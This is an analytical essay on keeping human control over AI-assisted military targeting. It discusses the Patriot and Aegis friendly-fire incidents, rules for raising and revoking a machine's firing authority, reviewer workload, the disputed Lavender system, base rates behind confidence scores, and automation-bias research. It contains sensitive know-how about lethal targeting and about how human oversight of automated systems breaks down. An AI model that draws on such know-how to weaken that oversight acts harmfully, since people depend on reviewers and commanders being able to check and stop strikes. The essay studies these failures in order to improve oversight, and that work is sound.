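The reply is that without estimates, commanders can persuade themselves that almost any strike is proportionate. Suppose a commander accepts eight expected deaths to destroy a fuel depot, then later refuses to accept two to destroy a more important bridge. Anyone who compares the figures can see that the commander owes an explanation, even though no formula shows which decision was wrong. Staff can also learn by comparing estimates with results. If the software forecasts 200 deaths over 50 strikes and investigators later find 450, the next commander will know not to trust a low estimate.

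The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the same estimate. It can be a good reason to stop a strike or refer it upwards, but it isn't enough to justify going ahead. If the limit is ten expected deaths, a strike expected to kill twelve people goes to a higher headquarters for a decision, but one expected to kill nine is not automatically allowed, because nine deaths would still be excessive for an empty warehouse. The software can supply the estimate, its margin of error and a list of what it leaves out. The commander should then write down, in words, why the advantage justifies the harm.

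### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have for decades divided authority between crews and machines in two very similar air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea. In both systems, the crew can identify tracks by hand, let the system identify them, have it pick out threats for the crew to engage, or let it fire unless someone stops it. CSET's 2024 study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that the two services used these options in opposite ways.

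| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a track | Two people in a van | Several qualified sailors, even when an automatic mode is on |
| Training | Before 2003, react quickly and trust the system | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment may be faulty |
| Accidents | Two allied aircraft in 2003, three dead | An airliner in 1988, nearly 300 dead |

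The Army did not start out with that preference. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that guidance in the 1980s told crews not to use the automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Because people were pleased with Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army gave the machine more authority and came to rely on the automatic mode in much busier skies. Hawley's warnings in 1992 did not change this.

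On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria were based on such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

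The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that batteries could remain in automatic mode without firing. FlightGlobal (2004) dates the second accident to 2 April. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's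 seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the impact killed the pilot.

The crew had decided to fire at the Tornado, but nobody had decided to fire at the F/A-18, because under that arrangement an order to get ready became an order to shoot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Over that many flights, a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would still make about two such mistakes. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. How much authority a machine should have therefore depends on what other aircraft are flying.

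The Navy's record shows that preferring human decisions does not guarantee correct ones either. In 1988 the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was a climbing airliner. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the jet that was hit ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link and identification equipment had been failing for weeks, though the crew believed both were working. The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack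 of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, so involving several people did not ensure that anyone would challenge the captain.

CSET concludes that neither service's approach is fail-safe. A more specific cause common to the Tornado and Gettysburg cases is that neither the people nor the machine received the aircraft's identity, and moving authority from one to the other would not have supplied it.

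### The case for control in the design

If last-minute decisions fail this often, perhaps people should exercise control earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat in a combat zone to a white van. Operators look at how each white van moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro says that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the operator is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill someone.

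His next premise is that any method, human or automatic, has to trade missed threats against false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 white vans carry bombs. On a sensitive setting, software flags 9 of the 10 and also 50 harmless vans. On a strict setting, it flags 6 and only 5 harmless ones. The sensitive setting finds 3 more bombs but flags 45 more harmless vans. If every flag led to an attack, anyone who chose the sensitive setting would be treating a missed bomb as at least 15 times as bad as an attack on a harmless van.

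Santoro argues persuasively that this choice should be left to doctrine and to politically accountable people, because individual operators will make it inconsistently. The designers must also decide what happens when a van is flagged. Even on the strict setting, 5 of 11 flagged vans are harmless, and the law presumes that people are civilians when there is doubt, so a flag might justify stopping a van but not destroying it.

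The final premise is that an operator who has no more information than the system, and can process far less of it, cannot reliably correct its mistakes. Santoro concludes that the main control should be in the system's design, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of approving each attack. Other industries offer some support for his doubts about approval. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that halted so often for trivial errors that its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed. One operator did so several times while the machine was giving a patient repeated overdoses. But Hawley finds that people are also very poor at monitoring automated systems for long periods, so Santoro's alternative gives operators another job they tend to do badly.

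Control by design has difficulty with new situations. Santoro replies that if a case is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a tired operator is unlikely to do better. That may be true of identifying the van, but an operator who cannot tell what an object is may still notice that something is odd and wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and it required no special skill at recognising missiles. Designers can build in a rule to hold fire in unfamiliar cases, provided the system can recognise them. Patriot's designers had made their choices in advance, as Santoro recommends, and their broad criteria helped cause the accident. This supports his view that design matters most, but it also shows that a badly designed system needs someone who can interrupt it.

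His argument is weakest when people have information that the machine lacks. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." A lawyer on the carrier group's staff had already noticed friendly markings on what the ship had identified as a missile. Software that takes in only radar tracks and identification signals would have neither piece of information. According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch still took almost five minutes to give any order to hold fire, so useful information has to reach someone who is ready to act on it. For any approval step, a headquarters can list what the approver can see or hear that the software does not receive. If the list is empty, the approver should be given another source of information or moved to a different job.

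Santoro proposes basing accountability on the distinctions that military justice already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be held more accountable than one who followed good procedures. This works when one person did something clearly wrong, but the Tornado inquiry found eight contributory factors, from the rules of engagement to the aircraft's equipment, and found that the crew had followed its rules. Everyone involved may have acted reasonably, in which case nobody would be held accountable for the two deaths.

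Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the incident. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, which Hawley considered unfair. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a person must be responsible, because a court can punish a commander but not a robot. Control by design can meet that requirement only if a named officer signs for each important setting, including the one that determines how many harmless vans the software will flag.

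*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends adding an outside check by certifying systems before the military awards a contract. Officials could then examine the design choices while they could still refuse them.

Santoro's case is strongest for missile defence, where nobody has time to learn more. It is much weaker for a planned attack on a fuel depot, where the staff may have days to call a liaison officer, send another drone or ask a local source about the workers. In a planned attack, a force can have both good settings and a real decision by the commander, and it has no reason to give up either.

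### A matrix for one headquarters

The Cove article proposes recording these choices in a matrix with three dimensions: the phase of targeting, the tempo and the role of the AI. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, the matrix would have 45 cells, which the article leaves for the Australian forces to fill.

Here is a smaller version for an invented division defending a port. Each cell gives the highest role the AI may have and the person responsible. "Support" means presenting information, "recommend" means proposing an answer, and "execute" means acting on it.

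| Phase | Deliberate (over 6 hours) | Dynamic (10 minutes to 6 hours) | Time-sensitive (under 10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Execute: software steers drones, and the collection manager reviews coverage daily | Execute: the collection manager can redirect any drone | Execute: same limits |
| Target development | Recommend: the targeting chief validates each target | Recommend: the targeting chief validates, using a second source | Support: nobody adds new targets |
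| Acquisition | Recommend: an intelligence officer confirms the target | Recommend: same | Recommend: the officer confirms or lets the target go |
| Engagement | Support: the commander decides, with legal advice | Recommend: the commander decides, and a second officer must agree if the estimate includes civilian deaths | Missiles over the sea zone: execute, with the air-defence officer supervising. Everything else: recommend, and the commander decides or holds fire |
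| Assessment | Recommend: an analyst confirms from a separate source | Recommend: same | Support: no repeat strike on the software's assessment alone |

The software's authority depends on the task as well as the time available. Software may steer drones at any tempo because a person can usually correct a bad route, though the daily review is needed in case it has ignored a district for a week. In target development, the software's role shrinks when time is short because nobody can properly vet a new target in under ten minutes. Only one cell lets the software fire, and that cell applies to one type of object in one area.

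A target can also move from one column to another during an operation. A launcher that the staff has watched for two days becomes time-sensitive when its crew starts the engine. The division can still use its earlier validation, so the commander has to decide only whether the situation has changed. If nobody had seen the launcher until that moment, there would be no earlier validation, and under this matrix the division would let it go. The commander should knowingly accept that military loss when signing the matrix.

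The officer in The Cove's account has to ask in the middle of the night whether the strike falls under Australian or allied standards. A matrix can settle beforehand which standards apply. The Cove also suggests flagging recommendations that come from a partner, use unverified training data or depend on a recently updated model. Under its proposal, a flag would change the paperwork and the later review. Our division could go further by lowering the AI's role one step for flagged recommendations, from "execute" to "recommend" or from "recommend" to "support", until our own staff has tested the source.

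### Raising the machine's authority and taking it back

Any such matrix needs a procedure for changing it, because an attack may be heavier than expected. Hawley accepts that large missile salvos can overwhelm a crew that insists on too much control. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to decide when automation starts. In our division, any operator may lower the machine's role immediately and without permission. Only the division commander may raise it, for one cell at a time, and the corps commander must agree if the change would let software fire at anything other than incoming missiles. Neither the software nor its supplier may raise it, so an update that adds a new automatic function arrives with that function turned off.

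An order raising the system's role has to state the type of target, the area, and the start and end times. For example, the commander might let the air-defence system fire automatically at drones as well as missiles for two hours. An alarm sounds ten minutes before the order expires so that the change does not surprise the crew during an attack. If the commander does not sign again, the system goes back to recommending. Without an end time, a temporary exception could become the normal setting, much as the Army kept relying on Patriot's automatic mode after the war that had seemed to justify it.

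Some events should return authority to people before the two hours are up:

- The identification equipment or data link fails.
- A friendly or civilian aircraft enters the area.
- The supervising officer loses the display or leaves the post.
- The system fires at something that nobody can identify afterwards.
- A proposed engagement reaches a threshold for escalation, where Annett and Giordano would also require a human checkpoint.

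The system should measure the state of its equipment directly, since the Gettysburg's crew wrongly believed that theirs was working. A high rate of fire should alert the supervising officer but not switch off the automatic mode, because the cause could be either failing software or a heavy attack on the port.

Handing control back to people is difficult in itself. Experiments with tasks like air traffic control suggest that people adapt better when automation switches on and off for gathering information or carrying out actions than when it does so for analysis and decisions. A crew that suddenly has to decide again therefore needs a simple starting rule, such as firing only at objects moving faster than any aircraft. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, which would help friendly pilots avoid the battery while its identification equipment is down. After the F/A-18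 accident, no headquarters should let one order mean both "prepare" and "fire". Our division requires a separate order for each, and the crew must read back the current mode before carrying out either.

The plan must also specify who will defend the port once the machine has lost its authority. After the second accident in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. According to Hawley, the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and the troops relying on it were lucky that Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

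## Designing the human review of AI recommendations

Most cells in the port division's matrix leave the decision with a person. Whether that person really decides anything depends on the review point, the step at which someone must examine an AI output before the process continues. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security" and sometimes makes accidents more likely. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a carrier catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely. A headquarters should not put a reviewer at a step that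 a computer handles more safely, and where it does want human judgement, it has to give the reviewer the means to exercise it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends striking a two-storey house as an enemy command post, and an intelligence captain has to accept or reject the recommendation. She needs enough time to open the sources, ask a question and wait for the reply. She also needs evidence that did not come from the software, such as a new drone image or a report from the nearest patrol. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who checked such a tool's output against the same faulty data might find that everything matched, even if the output was wrong.

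The captain also has to know how this particular system fails. If testers have told her that it confuses command posts with clinics, because both have aerials and a stream of visitors, she knows what to look for, which she wouldn't learn from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. The list of known failures should be short enough to read at the start of a shift, and testers should revise it whenever the supplier updates the model.

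The reviewer needs the power to refuse a strike, and her career must not suffer when she uses it. Ranking reviewers by approvals per shift discourages refusals, even if nobody forbids them. Her refusal should stop the strike unless a named commander overrules her in writing. She should also be able to answer "not enough information", since otherwise she has to guess. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form, a tired officer will approve more strikes, so the software should ask for a short written reason either way.

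Strengthening one condition rarely makes up for the lack of another. Fifteen minutes of review time helps little if the reviewer has only the software's summary to read, and a reviewer who is afraid to act on a second source gains little from having it.

### Two accounts of Lavender

The dispute over the Lavender system is largely about whether Israeli officers had these conditions. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), developers reportedly trained the system on the phone data, photos and social connections of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The training data also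 included some civil defence workers, so people whose data resembled theirs might have received higher scores.

One officer told Abraham of spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's marks were errors, but did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had marked someone.

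The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. A longer statement (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure its staff must follow.

| | Officers interviewed by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
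| Who identifies a target | Officers could adopt the list without a thorough check | A trained analyst, who may not rely on the database alone |
| Review | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | A second intelligence officer approves the target, then a commander decides on the strike |
| Errors | About 10% of marks | The tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error |
| Civilian deaths | 15 or 20 reportedly acceptable for one junior operative | A separate assessment for every strike, never by category |

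Some of these statements are compatible, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they say happened. Staff under pressure can skip an independent examination that the army requires. But the two sides contradict each other on whether a system scored people as suspected militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The officers' first-hand accounts are detailed enough to take seriously, but Meyer could not verify them.

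According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the reported 10% error rate comes from samples of the list that intelligence staff checked by hand for the first two weeks. The staff stopped checking after finding 90% accuracy, and from then on reportedly treated the list as "an order". Checking a sample can estimate the error rate, but it removes only the errors in the sample. Suppose the staff checked 500 of the 37,000 names and removed the 50 that were wrong. The other 36,500 would still include about 3,650 mistakes. Checking that each target was male would not catch any of the men listed by mistake.

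Whoever chose the cutoff score for identifying targets determined how many names the reviewers received and how many of those names were wrong. IEMed (2025) explains that a high cutoff reduces the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

Logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long officers kept each file open, which sources they consulted and how many names they rejected. If a tenth of the names were wrong and the officers rejected almost none, the review was failing, whatever the rules required. If they rejected a tenth or more, the IDF's account would be much more credible. The Cove argues that even as the IDF describes it, the procedure lacked the documentation to withstand independent review.

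### Three reviewers and a thousand recommendations

A headquarters can calculate in advance whether its reviewers will have to approve recommendations in 20 seconds. Suppose it keeps three reviewers on duty around the clock, for a total of 4,320 minutes a day. If handovers, meals and briefings take up 30% of that time, 3,024 minutes remain. If the software sends 1,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers can spend about three minutes on each.

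If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the three reviewers can complete about 200 a day. Checking all 1,000 would take 15,000 minutes, so the headquarters would need 15 reviewers on duty. With eight-hour shifts, it would need 45 people a day instead of nine, before allowing for leave and illness.

| Choice | What happens to 1,000 recommendations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the flow | 200 get 15 minutes each, and the rest wait or lapse | Lost targets |
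| Add people | All get 15 minutes | 36 more trained reviewers a day |
| Sort by risk | The riskiest 100 get 15 minutes, and the other 900 get about 1 minute 40 seconds | Little chance of finding errors among the 900 |

The cap is the safest choice when more people are not available, provided that unreviewed recommendations lapse instead of going through. The commander should choose which kinds of target people review first. Otherwise the software's ranking will determine which 200 recommendations they see.

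A daily average also doesn't show how long recommendations wait during busy hours. Three reviewers together can complete about eight checks an hour, so if 40 recommendations arrive at once, the last will wait nearly five hours. The headquarters can keep one reviewer free for urgent cases such as mobile launchers, but it should not let reviewers spend less time on each check as the queue grows.

Staff should sort cases by risk using facts they can establish separately from the software, such as the distance to the nearest homes and the type of target. If they sort by the software's confidence scores, the mistakes with the highest scores will get the least review. They should also give a random sample of the low-risk cases the full 15-minute check. Checking 45 of the 900 would take 675 minutes and leave about one minute for each of the others. If the sample contains more errors than the commander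 has agreed to accept, every low-risk case should get the full check.

The 15-minute review period should come from a trial. Experienced officers can review old cases with known answers, and the staff can see when extra time no longer helps the officers find more errors. The time needed will differ between a tank in a field and a flat in a city.

The same arithmetic applies to Gaza. By the IDF's figures, which Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At 15 minutes each, seven reviewers on duty could have checked them all. The pace therefore doesn't prove that reviews were hurried, but if they were, a shortage of people would be a weak excuse. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records the IDF's argument that its targeting staff work day and night, but long hours alone don't show how much time each target received.

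### What "94% confidence" means

In The Cove's night-time scenario, the recommendation arrives with a confidence of "point nine four". An officer could easily take this to mean the object has a 94% chance of being a real target. That reading may be badly wrong, depending on how the developers calculated the number and how common real targets are.

Suppose the figure means that the detector correctly classifies 94% of targets and 94% of other objects. It scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It correctly flags 94 of the launchers, but it also wrongly flags 6% of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 594 false alerts. Only 94 of its 688 alerts, or about 14%, are correct.

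If *b* is the share of objects that are real targets, the share of alerts that are correct is:

0.94*b* / (0.94*b* + 0.06(1 − *b*))

| Real targets among the objects | Correct alerts per 10,000 objects | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,700 | 300 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 940 | 540 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 594 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 599 | 1.5% |

A reviewer who rejects six alerts out of seven may therefore be doing the job well. The reported 90% for Lavender, by contrast, came from checking names already on the list, so it is the share of alerts that were correct and needs no such adjustment.

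The calculation also shows why independent evidence matters. Suppose a second sensor, also right 94% of the time, examines the 688 flagged objects and makes its mistakes independently of the detector. It confirms about 88 of the 94 launchers and only 36 of the 594 false alerts, so 71% of the confirmed alerts are correct, compared with 14% of the original alerts. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image as the detector would add much less, because they may make the same mistakes.

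Some developers calibrate their scores, so that 94% of the alerts marked 0.94 are correct. Calibrated scores are much more useful to a reviewer, but they are reliable only in conditions like those in the calibration data. If launchers made up 10% of the objects in those data but make up only 1% in a new area, about 59% of the alerts marked 0.94 there will be correct, even if launchers and other objects look the same as before.

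In *Military AI*, Oktenli proposes that a confidence score should never appear alone. The screen should also show the range of situations in which the developers validated the score, and whether the current case falls within it. If it does not, the system should automatically lose some of its authority to act. This is a sensible rule to write into a contract, though software often cannot recognise an unfamiliar case. A headquarters could also replace the score with a track record, such as "14 of the last 100 alerts like this were correct", as long as analysts have confirmed which of those 100 were correct.

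### Do people and AI judge better together?

The usual argument for human review is that people and software make different mistakes, so together they should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text.

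On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The researchers expressed these differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people choose among set options | −0.27 |
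| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

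This is bad news for a headquarters that expects a reviewer to improve an excellent system. AI has advanced a great deal since mid-2023, so it probably outperforms people on more tasks now than it did in these experiments. But few of the experiments resembled a targeting cell. Many participants were students or online workers, and some judged as few as 15 images.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a reviewer whose job is to stop bad strikes. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the wrong ones but also rejects 60 good ones. This leaves 80 errors instead of 50, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, but strikes on wrong targets fall from 50 to 20. The commander should judge whether that is worth the loss of 60 real targets, based on what the targets are and who is near them.

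Newer research suggests that people can learn to use AI better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same body of research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Participants typically had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. When participants received explanations and feedback, human–AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. When participants received explanations without feedback, the pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

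Reviewers in war get little feedback on their decisions. A reviewer may wait weeks to learn who was in a building, or never find out, and nobody may ever check the targets she rejected. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback makes it harder to learn.

People can use AI badly without relying on it too much. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists did no measurably better with a highly capable AI tool. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its assessment as separate evidence, although they and the AI were often looking at the same information. A targeting officer could similarly read an intercept, see the software reach the same conclusion from it, and count that agreement as further evidence.

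### Judging first, rival options, second approvers and planted errors

A headquarters can keep a reviewer's judgement independent by hiding the software's answer until she has recorded her own. Suppose the question is whether an object is a launcher, and the reviewer and the software are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of each other. They will both be wrong in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%, and the headquarters can send the disagreements to a senior analyst. If the reviewer instead sees the software's answer first, and as a result accepts half of the software's errors that she would otherwise have caught, the share of cases in which both are wrong rises to 5.5%.

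Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has often outperformed either alone, which is the best support for this design. But an officer cannot search every satellite image before looking at the software's results, and one who knows that an answer is coming may not put much effort into her own. A headquarters could use the design for strikes near civilians and for a random sample of other strikes.

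Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that people find it hard to choose another course when a system presents only one option or a few. Showing rival options addresses this problem. For the two-storey house, the screen could list a command post, a clinic and a telephone office as possible explanations of the aerials and visitors, with the evidence for and against each. It should also offer the choice of waiting, with an estimate of the likely consequences of the delay.

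The evidence for showing reviewers the case against a recommendation is weaker, because explanations have often failed to help. Contrary evidence also gives a busy officer more to read. The simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' war game rarely disagreed, so a headquarters should not rely on the model that made a recommendation for objections to it. An analyst or a separate system with different data would be a better source. If reviewers never choose a rival option in several hundred cases, the staff should check whether the rival options are realistic.

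A second approver is the most familiar safeguard, and the IDF's procedure includes one. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad recommendations, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. But if the second trusts the first, 30% still get through. The Gettysburg accident showed that adding people does not guarantee that anyone will challenge a decision. The second approver should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, use a different source where possible and report to a different superior. But fully checking every recommendation twice would halve the three reviewers' capacity, from 200 a day to 100.

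The Cove proposes requiring a second approver only for strikes that meet set conditions, such as a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from a partner's system. The unit would decide in advance who that person is and how much delay is acceptable. This saves time, but if the software also estimates civilian harm, a strike will bypass the second approver when that estimate is too low.

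Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A headquarters could add four false recommendations to the 200 that its reviewers check each day. After 30 days it would have 120 test cases, and if the reviewers had caught 90, it would know they miss about a quarter of errors like these. It could also tell reviewers immediately whether they had caught each planted error. Immediate feedback of this kind is seldom possible with real strikes. Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback give some reason to expect reviewers to improve, though the findings come from laboratory tasks.

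An error planted to test reviewers could become a real strike, so the software must block every planted case before an order can leave the headquarters, and staff must test that block separately. The planted cases must also resemble the system's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. If superiors use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start rejecting anything doubtful to protect their scores.

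### The Australian proposals

The Cove offers its procedures as examples for units to try in exercises, not as tested methods. In the spoken confidence check, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, which model produced it and any warning about the model's data, all in one statement. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike. This takes a few seconds and makes it harder to overlook that the model is new or that a partner supplied the data.

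However, a commander who hears the score read aloud and acknowledges "point nine four" may still be misled into thinking the target is almost certain. It would be better for the operator to announce how often alerts with that score have been correct in similar conditions. Units should also vary the drill in exercises by including the wrong model name or omitting a warning, since people can repeat familiar wording without listening to it.

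The warning flags for partner-supplied, recently updated or unverified systems are useful only if they are fairly rare. If 80% of recommendations carry a flag, reviewers will soon ignore the flags. In that case, the headquarters has a data problem it needs to fix before the next operation.

The legal officer's script has five questions:

1. Is this a lawful target on the evidence we hold, independent of the AI?
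2. Is the strike proportionate, given the collateral damage estimate?
3. Where did the data come from, and which flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

The independent-evidence question is the most valuable because it prevents the staff from checking the software's output against itself. The ten-seconds question is also clever because it prompts the lawyer to raise a doubt that might otherwise go unspoken. If the answer could change the decision, the commander has a reason to hold fire.

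In the scenario, the lawyer has 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds for each question. The unit can make this more realistic by establishing beforehand which rules of engagement apply and, when it connects a partner's system, where the partner's data come from. The lawyer then only has to confirm that nothing has changed, which leaves most of the 30 seconds for the evidence and the civilians. If these still need ten minutes, the headquarters at least knows from using the script that it is not ready to strike.

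### What a reviewer of single strikes cannot see

Even good reviews of individual strikes can miss a problem that appears only in the total. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike "tells us remarkably little" about who is dying or on what scale. Ben Daniel, who calls Israel's campaign genocidal, also criticises examining attacks one at a time, because each can look defensible while together they kill an enormous number of people.

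The argument applies to careful reviews as well as hurried ones. Suppose three conscientious reviewers together approve 150 strikes a day, and each strike is expected to kill two civilians. Every approval may be reasonable by itself, but the expected total is 300 deaths a day, or 9,000 in a month. A reviewer who sees only 50 of the strikes each day cannot judge whether the campaign is worth that many lives.

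A large death toll does not prove that any particular strike was unlawful, and reviewers should not reject a sound target because of strikes that others approved earlier in the day. But the commander should see the expected and known deaths for the whole campaign every day, next to what the strikes have achieved. The commander can then raise the standard for approval, stop attacking a whole class of targets or lower the cap on recommendations from 200 a day to 50.

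## Training commanders and staff

A review point works only if the reviewer can tell which recommendations to accept. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's bad advice (a commission error) or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

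Training that only makes staff trust software more leads them to accept more bad recommendations, and training that only makes them trust it less leads them to reject more good ones. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 90 of them are right. An officer who accepts every recommendation lets through ten bad strikes. After a lecture on AI failures, she becomes suspicious and rejects 30 recommendations roughly at random, which stops about three bad strikes and 27 good ones. She is no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Training should aim for her to catch about eight of the ten bad recommendations while rejecting only a handful of good ones. To do that, she has to trust the software more where it is reliable and less where it is not.

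Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than some laboratory figures suggest. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people used a very reliable but imperfect aid. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice nearly every time. Of 13 experiments covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check anything.

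### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and had five practice rounds with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their initial answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

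People's background in AI, a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience, affected how often they changed their answers on AI advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

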